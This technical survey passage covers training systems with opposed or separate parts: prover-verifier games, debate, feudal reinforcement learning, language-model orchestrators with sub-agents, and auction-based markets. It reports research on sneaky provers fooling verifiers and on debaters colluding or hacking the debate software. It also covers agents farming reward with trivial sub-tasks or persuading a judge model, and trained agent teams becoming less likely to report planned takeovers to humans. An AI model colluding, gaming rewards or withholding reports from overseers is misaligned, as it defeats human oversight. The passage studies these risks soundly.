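| Correct, score 0.6 above average | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, score 0.6 above average | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct or wrong, score below average | −1 | −1 |

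The verifier and the prover are opponents only when the prover plays the sneaky role. Let w be the weight the verifier gives to some feature of a solution, such as a clearly stated calculation. Let x and z measure how strongly the feature appears in correct helpful solutions and in wrong sneaky ones. In a simplified version, the verifier's loss is −w(x − z), the helpful prover's is −wx and the sneaky prover's is −wz. The cross-terms between w and x are both −1, so the verifier and the helpful prover descend a common function. The cross-terms between w and z are 1 and −1, so the sneaky prover alone makes the composite fail the single-function test.

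Kirchner and colleagues train the two models in turn. In each round, they first train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds, then freeze it and train a prover against it. Both models restart from the same starting point each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. Each new verifier therefore trains on old tricks as well as recent ones, which should help prevent the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared in debate.

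Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the untrained prover's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than the solutions of a prover trained only for correctness. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

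The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new sneaky provers, some with different rewards. Once a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute was past the first round, none of them found a weakness in it within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable until the later rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the two models were so similar that the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

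### One network on both sides

Kenton et al. and Kirchner et al. both use one network for the opposing roles, with only the prompt specifying which role it takes. This seems to turn the two opponents back into one system. In the small debate game, both sides would be honest with the same probability θ, and each side's chance of winning would be one half whatever the value of θ. The slope of this reward in θ is zero, so the network would learn nothing from it.

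Training avoids this by crediting each side's reward only to that side's own statements. Each debater's statements then contribute a gradient of p − ½ with respect to θ, for a total of 2p − 1. The network therefore becomes more honest whenever p exceeds one half, even though its average reward never changes.

Two roles that share a network can still oppose each other, because a large network can behave very differently under different prompts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic became more adversarial toward the generator during training, even though every update to one also changed the other. Sharing a network can also make the roles interfere with each other, which Kirchner and colleagues suspect is why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round.

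Irving and colleagues favoured sharing weights between the debaters because it makes them equally strong. A much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. The gradient through those activations must be blocked, because training could otherwise adjust one debater's activations to make the other argue badly.

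A reward that both sides can raise together is more dangerous than shared weights. Suppose both debaters in the small game receive a bonus b when they give the same answer. If both lie, each receives 0.5 + b, and a debater that switches to the truth receives p. When p is 0.7, any bonus above 0.2 makes lying together a Nash equilibrium. Honesty remains an equilibrium, and training could reach either one. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also note that a capable debater might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever.

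Kirchner and colleagues tried giving the prover no assigned role and rewarding it only with the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people did not become noticeably better at checking the solutions. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that allowing draws, which removes the strict opposition between the players, did no better than training without a critic.

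### Whether opposed models would collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected that designers could prevent AI systems from colluding. He argued that collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and differ more in their knowledge, abilities and tasks. Designers can create these conditions by training systems separately, restricting communication between them and rewarding each for finding faults in the others' work. Collusion would succeed only if every system that could expose the deception took part.

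Debate meets the last of these conditions but usually not the first. Two copies of one network have the same knowledge and blind spots, and they could coordinate without exchanging messages. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that copies may call for a notion of rationality other than best response, and they give an example of a group that counts as one agent only under such a notion. In the small game, for example, a debater that plays a best response is honest whenever p exceeds one half. A debater that instead assumes its copy will make the same choice as it does expects to win half the time whether or not it is honest, so the game gives it no reason to prefer the truth.

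This objection applies to models that reason about their copies, but the training step still rewards whichever statements win, so it would work against such collusion as long as the debaters sometimes act differently and the judge notices. Using different networks would answer the objection more directly, but separate weights would take twice the memory, and the designers would need another way to keep the two sides equally strong.

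Kenton and colleagues came close to testing collusion by telling the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, including by defending the generator's mistakes. This gave the two roles a common aim that conflicted with their rewards. The generator soon ignored its instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate with the same weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors in correct solutions, and the judge became less reliable. However, a prompt instruction creates only a weak common aim, and Kenton and colleagues left the harder case, where the deceptive behaviour comes from earlier training, to future work.

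## Managers and workers with separate rewards

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task between a manager and a worker. Unlike debaters, the two are meant to cooperate, but they receive different rewards. The manager sets subgoals and receives the reward for the task, while the worker takes the actions and receives a reward for reaching the subgoals. AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of visiting a friend, where the traveller decides to put on shoes and catch a bus before deciding on any single step.

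Subgoals are useful when a task's reward comes late. A system may take hundreds of actions before it receives any reward, which leaves little evidence of which actions helped. Rewarding the worker for reaching a subgoal gives it feedback much sooner, but it also gives the worker an objective other than the task.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993) modeled the managers in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* on feudal lords with absolute power. Each manager sets tasks for its sub-manager and rewards or punishes it, but must itself satisfy the manager above. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

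This hierarchy has two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was good. A sub-manager that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the system has completed the whole task. Under information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices. A manager receives a coarse description of the world, and a sub-manager doesn't receive the order its manager was given from above.

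Dayan and Hinton tested the hierarchy in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager in charge of an area could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. The manager learned from a move only if every level below had obeyed, because otherwise it would attribute the results of disobedience to its order.

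The feudal system was slower at first than a standard learner without a hierarchy because many of its early actions served no higher-level purpose, but it later found the goal in fewer steps. Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal, a small version of the single-agent test. The feudal system kept searching the old location for a while, but then it again explored more efficiently than the standard learner because its lower levels could still navigate. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system and advised caution in interpreting the results.

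Hiding information also had a drawback in the maze. In one square, the trained system moved north although the route south was better, because the division into areas did not fit the barrier. A sub-manager that knew the higher-level order could sometimes bypass its manager, but it would then have to learn about the whole maze, which the hierarchy was meant to avoid. Modeling the system as a single agent that always takes the best route would therefore predict most of its moves, but not all.

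### How FeUdal Networks set and reward goals

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a manager and a worker from neural networks that share an image-processing module. The manager converts the processed image into a state s, which is a list of numbers, and outputs a goal g, a unit vector giving the direction in which s should change over the next ten steps. The worker combines recent goals with the current image to choose each action. The layer that feeds the goals to the worker has no constant term, so the worker can't learn to ignore the manager by replacing the goals with a fixed input.

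At each step, the worker's reward for following goals is

r = (1/10) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to 10.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The formula compares each of the last ten goals with the state's movement since the manager set that goal. In one comparison, for example, the goal might be (1, 0) and the movement (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The worker receives this 0.8 as a reward even if the task itself gives none.

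The manager learns from the task reward alone. The update turns the goal toward the direction in which the state actually moved if the reward that followed was higher than the manager's critic predicted, and away from that direction if it was lower. In the example, a higher reward than predicted would turn the goal from (1, 0) toward (0.8, 0.6), so the manager learns to set goals in directions that have led to higher rewards than predicted.

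The worker receives the manager's goals as inputs, but no gradient passes from the worker back to the manager. The manager's update also blocks the gradient through the state, so it treats the observed movement as fixed. Without this second block, the manager could change how it represents states until any movement appeared to follow its goal.

Vezhnevets and colleagues depart from strict reward hiding by also giving the worker the task reward. The worker maximizes R + αRᴵ, where R is the discounted task reward, Rᴵ is the discounted reward for following goals, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of Rᴵ relative to the task reward. With α = 0.5, the movement in the example adds 0.4 to the worker's reward. If the worker could instead collect an object worth 1 in task reward by moving at right angles to the goal, it would gain more from that step by disobeying.

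The manager and worker also discount the task reward differently. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the discount factor was 0.999 for the manager and 0.99 for the worker, so a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value for the manager but less than 1% for the worker. The manager's goals therefore have to lead the worker toward distant rewards that would otherwise have almost no effect on its behavior.

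### Comparison with end-to-end training

The manager and worker could instead learn as a single network, with gradients from the task reward passing through the worker into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues argued that the manager's goals would then lose their meaning and become ordinary internal variables.

A model with two parameters, g and w, shows why. A worker starts at 0 on a line and must reach 1. The manager orders it to go to g, and it goes to wg, where w is a multiplier it has learned. End-to-end training gives both parts the same loss, ½(wg − 1)², so they pass the single-function test. But this loss is zero whenever wg = 1, so it doesn't penalize the manager for ordering the worker to go to 10 if w is 0.1.

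With separate rewards, the manager keeps the loss ½(wg − 1)², but the worker's loss becomes ½(wg − g)², half the squared distance between the result wg and the order g. The worker then learns w = 1 for any nonzero order, so an order of 10 produces a result of 10. At the equilibrium g = w = 1, J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the pair fails the single-function test for the same reason as the actor and critic. Letcher and colleagues also list FeUdal Networks among the methods that do not optimize a single objective.

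The difference matters when the task changes, for example when the target moves from 1 to 3. With separate rewards, the worker's slope is zero, so only the manager changes, raising its order to 3. With end-to-end training and small steps, g and w both rise to about 1.73. The worker reaches 3 in either case, but after end-to-end training it overshoots any other order by 73%.

In experiments on Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the same network end to end without the reward for following goals. It learned somewhat but scored much worse than the full design, which mixes that reward with the task reward. A purely feudal version, whose worker received no task reward, did better than the other variants but still worse than the full design. Adding a separate reward can therefore improve task performance, even when the designer cares only about the task reward.

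The full design also did well against a standard recurrent network with about the same number of parameters. In Montezuma's Revenge, it solved the first room in under 200 million observations, while the standard network needed more than 300 million, and it eventually scored up to 2,600 points. It scored lower than the standard network in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien, and long-term planning seems to matter little in the first two. These learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they show what each method can achieve with tuning but don't measure how reliably it works.

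Option-critic, another method from 2017, takes the end-to-end approach. An option is a small policy that runs until its own stopping rule ends it, and a higher-level policy then chooses the next option. The options, stopping rules and higher-level policy are all trained on the same task return. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the hierarchy tends to collapse so that either a single option solves the whole task, or the higher-level policy switches options at every step and the options decide almost nothing. The return doesn't reward keeping the levels distinct, because a single option with a large enough network can do anything that several can. Designers usually add terms to the loss to prevent this collapse.

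FeUdal Networks scored about as well as option-critic in Seaquest, twice as high in Ms. Pac-Man and more than 20 times as high in Asterix. However, Vezhnevets and colleagues compared their results with published option-critic scores and used a stronger underlying learning method. The comparison with their own end-to-end variant is better evidence about the effect of the rewards.

### Learning with a changing worker

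A manager's experience goes out of date as its worker improves. Suppose the worker's multiplier is 0.5 early in training, so an order of 2 takes the worker to the target at 1. The manager stores this success. Later the multiplier rises to 1, and the same order takes the worker past the target to 2. A manager that keeps learning from the stored success would repeat an order that no longer works.

FeUdal Networks mostly avoid this problem by learning only from recent experience, but they need a great deal of it. HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, corrects old experience so that the manager can reuse it. For each stored stretch of steps, HIRO looks for the goal that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the old actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change of state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that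 change. In the example, the current worker would go to 1 if the order were 1, so HIRO changes the stored order from 2 to 1 and leaves the task reward unchanged. The worker never receives the task reward and is rewarded only for how close it comes to the manager's goal.

In 2019, Nachum and colleagues studied why such hierarchies help, using simulated robots that walked through mazes and pushed blocks. They attributed most of the benefit to better exploration, since a worker that pursues one subgoal for several steps covers more ground than one that varies its actions at random. Simpler exploration methods without a manager worked about as well. Dayan and Hinton had also attributed their maze results to better exploration. If exploration is the main benefit, the separate reward may be needed only during training.

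### When the pair acts as one agent

The manager and worker on the line can fail the single-function test and still pass the single-agent test. The table shows where the pair settles after several changes, including one that halves all the worker's movements.

| Change | Manager's order | Worker's multiplier | Point reached | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target moves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
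| Movements halve | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Movements halve, worker frozen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target moves, manager frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A model that treats the pair as a single agent whose goal is to reach the target predicts the first four results. It can leave out the manager's order and the worker, much as a model of an actor-critic pair could leave out the critic. Freezing the worker does less damage than freezing a critic or discriminator, because the manager can adjust its orders to the worker's behavior. Only the manager has information about the target, so freezing it leaves the pair with an outdated goal.

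Vezhnevets and colleagues made a change much like the third one in the table. They trained their system on games in which every chosen action ran for four frames, then removed the repetition and continued training. In every game they tried, the transferred system learned faster than one trained from scratch. The standard network benefited from transfer in only one game. The researchers had adjusted the manager's timing by hand, so the system did not adapt entirely by itself.

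These results depend on two conditions. The manager must choose subgoals only for their effect on the task, and the worker must be able to carry out any useful subgoal the manager could set. The second condition can fail even at an equilibrium. Suppose the best route leads through a door that the worker can't open. The manager never sets that route as a subgoal because the worker would fail, and the worker never learns to open the door because it gets no reward for doing so. Each agent's behavior is a best response to the other's, but a single agent would have learned to use the door. FeUdal Networks occasionally replace the manager's subgoal with a random one, which gives the worker some practice with unfamiliar subgoals.

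A worker can also meet a subgoal as specified without doing what the manager needs. The cosine reward ignores distance, so a movement of (0.08, 0.06) earns the same 0.8 as one of (0.8, 0.6). A worker with no other reward could take tiny steps in the right direction and still receive the full reward. Giving it the task reward as well reduces this problem.

A manager has an incentive to set easy goals when designers reward it for subgoals that the worker completes as well as for the task itself, as some developers of language models have done. If it earns only the task reward, it gains nothing by setting easy goals.

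### Orchestrators with frozen sub-agents

In many language-model systems, an orchestrator splits a request into sub-tasks, gives each to a sub-agent in a written instruction, and combines their reports. The sub-agents can work at the same time, and their long search records don't fill up the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator and the sub-agents are often copies of one model with different prompts. Developers began training such systems with reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2025 and 2026.

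The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator of its Agent Swarm. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each sub-agent did. Moonshot therefore froze the sub-agents at earlier versions of the model and treated their reports as observations from the environment. The orchestrator learns to make the best use of these fixed sub-agents. Since it is the only learner, the question of a shared objective does not arise during training.

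The orchestrator's reward still had three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the task result. Without r_parallel, which rewards starting sub-agents, the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself. The report calls this serial collapse, and it resembles what happens in option-critic when a single option takes over. But an orchestrator can earn r_parallel by starting many sub-agents that do nothing useful, so r_finish rewards the share of sub-tasks they complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task result counted by the end.

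On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Agent Swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. This gap exaggerates the benefit of delegation, because the single agent reached 74.9% when it was allowed to clear its context during the search. On another search test, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The report does not compare frozen sub-agents with trained ones.

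Freezing sub-agents during training can also cause problems afterward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, point out that developers may put the newly trained model into both roles, which gives the orchestrator workers it never trained with. In the table, a manager that has learned to order 2 from a frozen worker would overshoot the target if an improved worker with a multiplier of 2 replaced it.

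### One reward for the whole team

If every agent receives the same reward, the average update follows the slope of that reward, apart from approximations such as clipping. The team then passes the single-function test whether or not its members share weights. In *TeamGym* (2026), a coordinator had to gather information divided among the participants. The coordinator and participants had separate weights but received the same team payoff. Over 80 updates, their average score on problems about contracts rose from 11.97% to 22.38%, and the coordinator learned to question every participant. In *HiMA-Ecom* (2025), joint training on the final response alone raised the score of a group of small shopping assistants from 35.0% to 44.0%. Neither result shows whether separate rewards would have done better.

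A shared reward is a noisy measure of each sub-agent's contribution. Suppose each of ten sub-agents independently adds 1 or 0 to the team's result with equal probability. One sub-agent's success changes the total by 1, while the combined contribution of the other nine varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 sub-agents, that standard deviation rises to about 5, so training needs many more samples to estimate what any one of them contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related failure, free-riding, in which a sub-agent does almost nothing and still receives the same credit as the others.

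The largest of these experiments suggests that such noise is manageable. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a company with a CEO and up to eight specialists. The agents shared their weights and communicated through a message board. Every word the agents wrote received the same credit, based on the team's total reward, and a time limit gave them a reason to divide the work. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps.

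With eight specialists available, the trained model scored 39.0% on a set of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. The team did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Much of this gain came from extra computation, since a single agent allowed to write as much text as the team recovered about four fifths of it. The team reached similar scores roughly three times as fast. Two models without this training did worse as teams than alone on most benchmarks, so the ability to work together seems to have come from the training.

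The agents also developed a hierarchy that their reward did not specify. On software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11%. Agents reviewed one another's work in 67% of runs by the end, up from 40%. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers, these specialists received no separate reward for obeying, and every agent could read the full record of the others' work.

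Zarov and colleagues tested how the team behaved toward people outside it. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but they became less likely to report a planned takeover or a cyberattack to humans. In a scenario involving a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. Drexler proposed a reward for finding faults, which a single team reward provides only if reporting a fault improves the team's score.

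### Separate rewards for sub-tasks

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) compared a manager and several workers, each with separate rewards, with a team that shared one reward. The hierarchy did better, especially with larger teams, as long as the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage with language models. Their agents can start copies of themselves to solve sub-tasks, and those copies can start further copies. In one experiment, the agents had to craft items from ingredients that they might have to craft first. The system solved 89% of the test problems when each agent was rewarded for its own sub-task, and 79% when every agent received the top agent's reward. The separate rewards are reward hiding again, since a sub-agent that succeeded could earn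 its reward even if the whole task failed.

Both figures come from runs that gave each level of the hierarchy equal total weight. Without this weighting, the many sub-agents at lower levels dominated training, and the scores fell to 75% and 61%. How the parts' objectives were weighted therefore mattered at least as much as whether rewards were separate or shared. The crafting task also favours separate rewards because a program can check exactly whether an agent has made the requested item. For web research, Gandhi and colleagues had to use another language model to judge the sub-agents, so a sub-agent could learn what persuades the judge.

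They also tested giving an agent a bonus for its sub-agents' successes. If the bonus is 0.4 times the share of sub-tasks that succeed, an agent that solves its own task and delegates four sub-tasks, three of them successfully, earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the bonus is 0.4 for each success, ten trivial sub-tasks earn 4, which is four times the reward for the task itself. With a bonus for each success, the agents created more and more easy, unnecessary sub-tasks, and their success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. With the share-based bonus, training stayed stable. The share-based bonus still gives the same reward for one trivial sub-task as for one useful sub-task, but an agent cannot increase it by creating more trivial ones.

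Wu and colleagues compared keeping sub-agents frozen, training them on a shared reward and training them on a partly separate reward, all under the same conditions. Their method, LEAD-RL, starts from the team's result and corrects each sub-agent's credit. During training, a language model is given the right answer, but not whether the team succeeded, and labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report can receive only positive credit and a harmful one only negative credit, while a neutral one receives the same credit as the team.

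Suppose one of four attempts at a question succeeds. As in the earlier example of group relative policy optimization, the successful team's credit is 1.73 and each failed team's is −0.58. A misleading report in the successful attempt receives zero instead of 1.73, and a useful report in a failed attempt receives zero instead of −0.58. The orchestrator always receives its team's credit.

The table gives the results on BrowseComp. Cost is the average number of steps per question, counting only the longest branch when several run in parallel.

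| Training | Correct answers | Cost | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Shared reward | 71.0% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Corrected credit | 73.5% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

The differences in accuracy are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points, and the order of the two lowest scores could easily be due to chance. The reduction in cost is more convincing, especially since training did not reward it. The improvement in the reports is weaker evidence, because the labels that measured it follow the same rules as the training labels.

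The shared reward slightly lowered accuracy for Wu and colleagues, although it worked for Zarov and colleagues, possibly because Wu and colleagues trained on only four attempts per question, which leaves more noise in a shared signal, while Zarov and colleagues used large batches. Corrected credit reduces this noise but no longer follows the exact gradient of the team's reward. It also makes the sub-agents' rewards depend on how the judge scores their reports, so a sub-agent that learned to get undeserved high scores would keep its credit even when its report misled the orchestrator.

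## Self-interested parts joined by an auction or a vote

In a market, the parts pay one another, whereas in a hierarchy a manager or designer decides what to reward each worker for. No part of a market needs an objective that refers to the whole system. Whether the parts' separate gains add up to one objective depends on who pays whom, and how much. In an early machine-learning market of this kind, some parts grew rich without contributing anything.

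### The bucket brigade and its parasites

John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, consist of many small rules that each link a condition to an action. Holland's bucket brigade algorithm uses payments to spread a delayed reward among the rules that led to it. Each rule that acts pays part of its wealth to the rule that acted just before it, and the last rule to act collects the reward.

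Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analysed a simplified version. Each rule has a strength, which serves as its wealth, and bids a fixed fraction of it, such as a tenth. A rule can act when its conditions fit the current state, and a higher bid gives it a higher chance of acting. Suppose a rule with strength 100 acts and a rule with strength 500 acts next. The earlier rule pays its bid of 10 and receives the later rule's bid of 50, so its strength rises to 140. If the two keep acting in this order and the later rule stays at 500, the earlier rule's strength approaches 500. At equilibrium, all the rules in a chain have equal strength, so the reward reaches the rule that started the chain even though the system keeps no record of the chain.

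The problem arises when one rule belongs to two chains. In Grefenstette's example, a game begins at random in one of two positions. From one, the moves lead to a big win worth 1,000. From the other, the system can choose a move that leads to a small win worth 300 or one that leads to a loss worth 0. The same rule makes the final move before the big win and before the loss, because its condition fits the position in both cases.

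After 1,000 games, the rule for the losing move had a strength of 644 and the rule for the small win had 300, so the system was choosing the losing move about two times in three. The losing move never led to a reward. Its rule got its strength from payments by the final rule, which earned its own strength in the games with big wins and bid the same fraction of it when a loss was coming. A single agent pursuing the reward would have taken the small win, so this market fails the single-agent test.

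In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls rules parasites if they gain wealth by activating useful rules without contributing anything. The problem proved hard to solve, and some researchers gave up on local payments. They instead evolved whole sets of rules, which survived or disappeared together according to their overall performance.

Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with an alternative called profit sharing, which waits until the game ends and then credits the final reward to every rule that took part. With profit sharing, the strength of the losing rule fell to 4, and the average reward over the 1,000 games was 628 out of a possible 650, compared with 526 for the bucket brigade. In a larger task with 288 states, where random moves earned 250 and perfect play 1,000, profit sharing earned 632 and the bucket brigade 468. But profit sharing requires keeping a record of which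 rules acted and deciding where one episode ends and the next begins.

Schmidhuber changed the bucket brigade so that parts set their own bids, and payments between them kept the total amount of money constant. The next major attempt was the Hayek machine, which Baum introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* in 1996. It treats the right to act as property that the current owner sells to the highest bidder. Baum wanted the price of this right to become an estimate of the future reward from using a given part. The part with the highest estimate would then act, and a new part could enter the market only if it was worth more than its direct competitors. The machine learned to solve difficult block-stacking puzzles. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes strict property rights as the machine's main advance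 over earlier markets. But nobody had yet proved that parts seeking their own profit would settle on the right bids.

### Why a second-price auction rewards true bids

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied a proof by changing the price the winning bidder pays. In its system, each part performs one fixed action and learns how much to bid for the right to perform it in each state. The parts compete in a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder acts but pays only the second-highest bid.

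Chang and colleagues' simplest task has one state and four actions, which earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If each part bids the reward for its own action, the part with the 0.8 action wins, pays 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.2. The table shows what happens when one part bids a different amount.

| Bids | Value of the winner's action | Price | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts bid their true values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
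| The part worth 0.8 bids 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The part worth 0.8 bids 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The part worth 0.6 bids 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A part's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Winning is profitable exactly when the highest rival bid is below the value of the part's action, and a part that bids its true value wins in exactly those cases. This holds whatever the other parts bid, so no part has to predict its rivals' bids. If winners paid their own bids, as in the bucket brigade, the part worth 0.8 would do best to bid just above 0.6, and its bid would no longer measure its value.

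Most tasks take more than one step, so the winner also sells the state it produces. Its income is the immediate reward plus the discounted highest bid in the next auction. Suppose the four-action task is the last step of a longer one, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the step before it, one part can end the task for a reward of 0.5. Another part earns no immediate reward but leads to the last step, where the highest bid is 0.8, so its action is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second part outbids the first, and the system gives up the immediate reward for a larger one later.

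Letting bids vary by state also fixes the flaw in Grefenstette's game. The final rule could bid up to 1,000 before the big win and nothing before the loss, so the rule that makes the losing move would have no income.

### What the theorem guarantees

In their main theorem, Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every part to bid what they call the optimal societal value of its action. This is the total discounted reward to expect if the part acts now and the best part acts at every later step. At that equilibrium, the highest bidder is always the part whose action is best for the whole system, so parts that seek only their own profit follow the policy with the highest total reward.

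For a task with a fixed number of steps, the proof works backwards from the last step, which is an ordinary Vickrey auction, so truthful bids are best. Those bids fix the resale prices for the step before, making it an ordinary Vickrey auction too, and so on back to the first step. In this case, truthful bidding is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding every strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. For tasks without a fixed end, the theorem shows only that this equilibrium exists.

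The result assumes that every part observes the full state, has accurate values for its actions, and treats each auction as a separate decision, ignoring how its bid affects its later profits. The policy is optimal only among the actions that the available parts can perform. The theorem also does not rule out collusion. If two parts were both worth 0.8, they could agree that one would bid nothing, which would lower the price from 0.8 to 0.6.

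Another problem is that the buyer pays less than the seller receives. In the four-action task, the winner bids 0.8 and pays 0.6, but the previous winner is credited with 0.8. The winner could bid 5 and still pay 0.6. The part that acts one step earlier would then value its action at 4.5. It would outbid even a part that could end the task with a reward of 1, although that reward is more than the last step is really worth. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

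The remedy is to give every part a clone that performs the same action. At the equilibrium with true bids, both copies of the best part bid 0.8, so the winner pays 0.8 and no money is created. The clones should also discourage parts from bidding too much or too little. Without clones, two parts worth 1 and 2 can settle at bids of 100 and 0. The better part would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no reason to raise its bid, and the worse part always acts.

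Clones do not remove this bad equilibrium if they bid independently. With two copies of each part and bids of 100, 0, 0 and 0, there is still no part that can gain by changing only its own bid. But if the two copies share one bidding network, both bid about 100, and the winner pays about 100 for an action worth 1. Chang and colleagues used shared networks for clones in their main experiments. They also tried separate networks and found little difference in overall performance, so the bad equilibrium may be rare in practice.

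### How the auctions performed

In the four-action task, the parts with clones learned bids closer to the true values than parts under any of the other payment schemes, and they chose the best action most reliably. Chang and colleagues left out some parts at random in each round because a part that never won would never learn its value.

Training did not match the theorem on a longer task, in which the system had to move along a row of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. Without clones, the system failed to learn the best policy. With clones, the payments in the theorem still produced bubbles, and parts that moved away from the reward outbid parts that moved toward it. The bidding networks drew their bids at random from a learned distribution, so two clones rarely bid the same amount, and the seller still received more than the buyer paid. The most efficient version gave the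 seller the second-highest bid, which was also what the buyer paid.

That version depends on clones even more. In another task, the system can move back and forth between two positions, A and B, and earn 0.5 per step, or stay at B and earn 0.3 per step. At A, the only action besides moving to B leads to endless losses, so the part that would take it bids nothing. Without clones, the second-highest bid at A is zero, so a part that moves the system from B to A earns only its immediate 0.5. The part that stays at B earns 0.3 and then sells B again at the second-highest bid there, which is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, it can bid 0.8. It wins every auction, so the system stays at B even though moving would earn more. With clones, the second-highest bid at A matches the highest, and the system learned a better policy.

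Chang and colleagues also tested a change of goal, much as the single-agent test requires. They gave a system ready-made skills for opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue one, and rewarded it only for reaching the green square. When they moved the reward to the blue square, the market adapted much faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and it changed fewer of its weights. They propose that local payments let each part relearn its own value without disturbing the others, but they describe this evidence as suggestive.

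In the last experiment, the parts rotated and shifted handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognize them, and it classified about 93% correctly. The tasks are small, with fixed actions or skills, and most results average three or five training runs. Chang and colleagues leave open how such markets behave while the parts are still learning.

The single-function test suggests one reason this is hard to analyse. Suppose each bid moves toward the value of its action. Earlier bids then depend on later ones, but later bids don't depend on earlier ones, as in a critic's temporal-difference update, so there is no potential function. If bidding settles at the true values, the market still passes the single-agent test, because it chooses the actions that a single reward-maximizer would, and finds new actions when the rewards change.

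### Markets since 2025

Each part in Chang and colleagues' market has to estimate the value of the whole state, even if its action affects only a small piece of it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the state into goods, so that each part buys only what it needs and several parts can work at once. The prices are then harder to find than in an auction, because the value of one good can depend on which others a buyer holds. Computing prices that balance supply and demand is often intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that a method for doing so is available.

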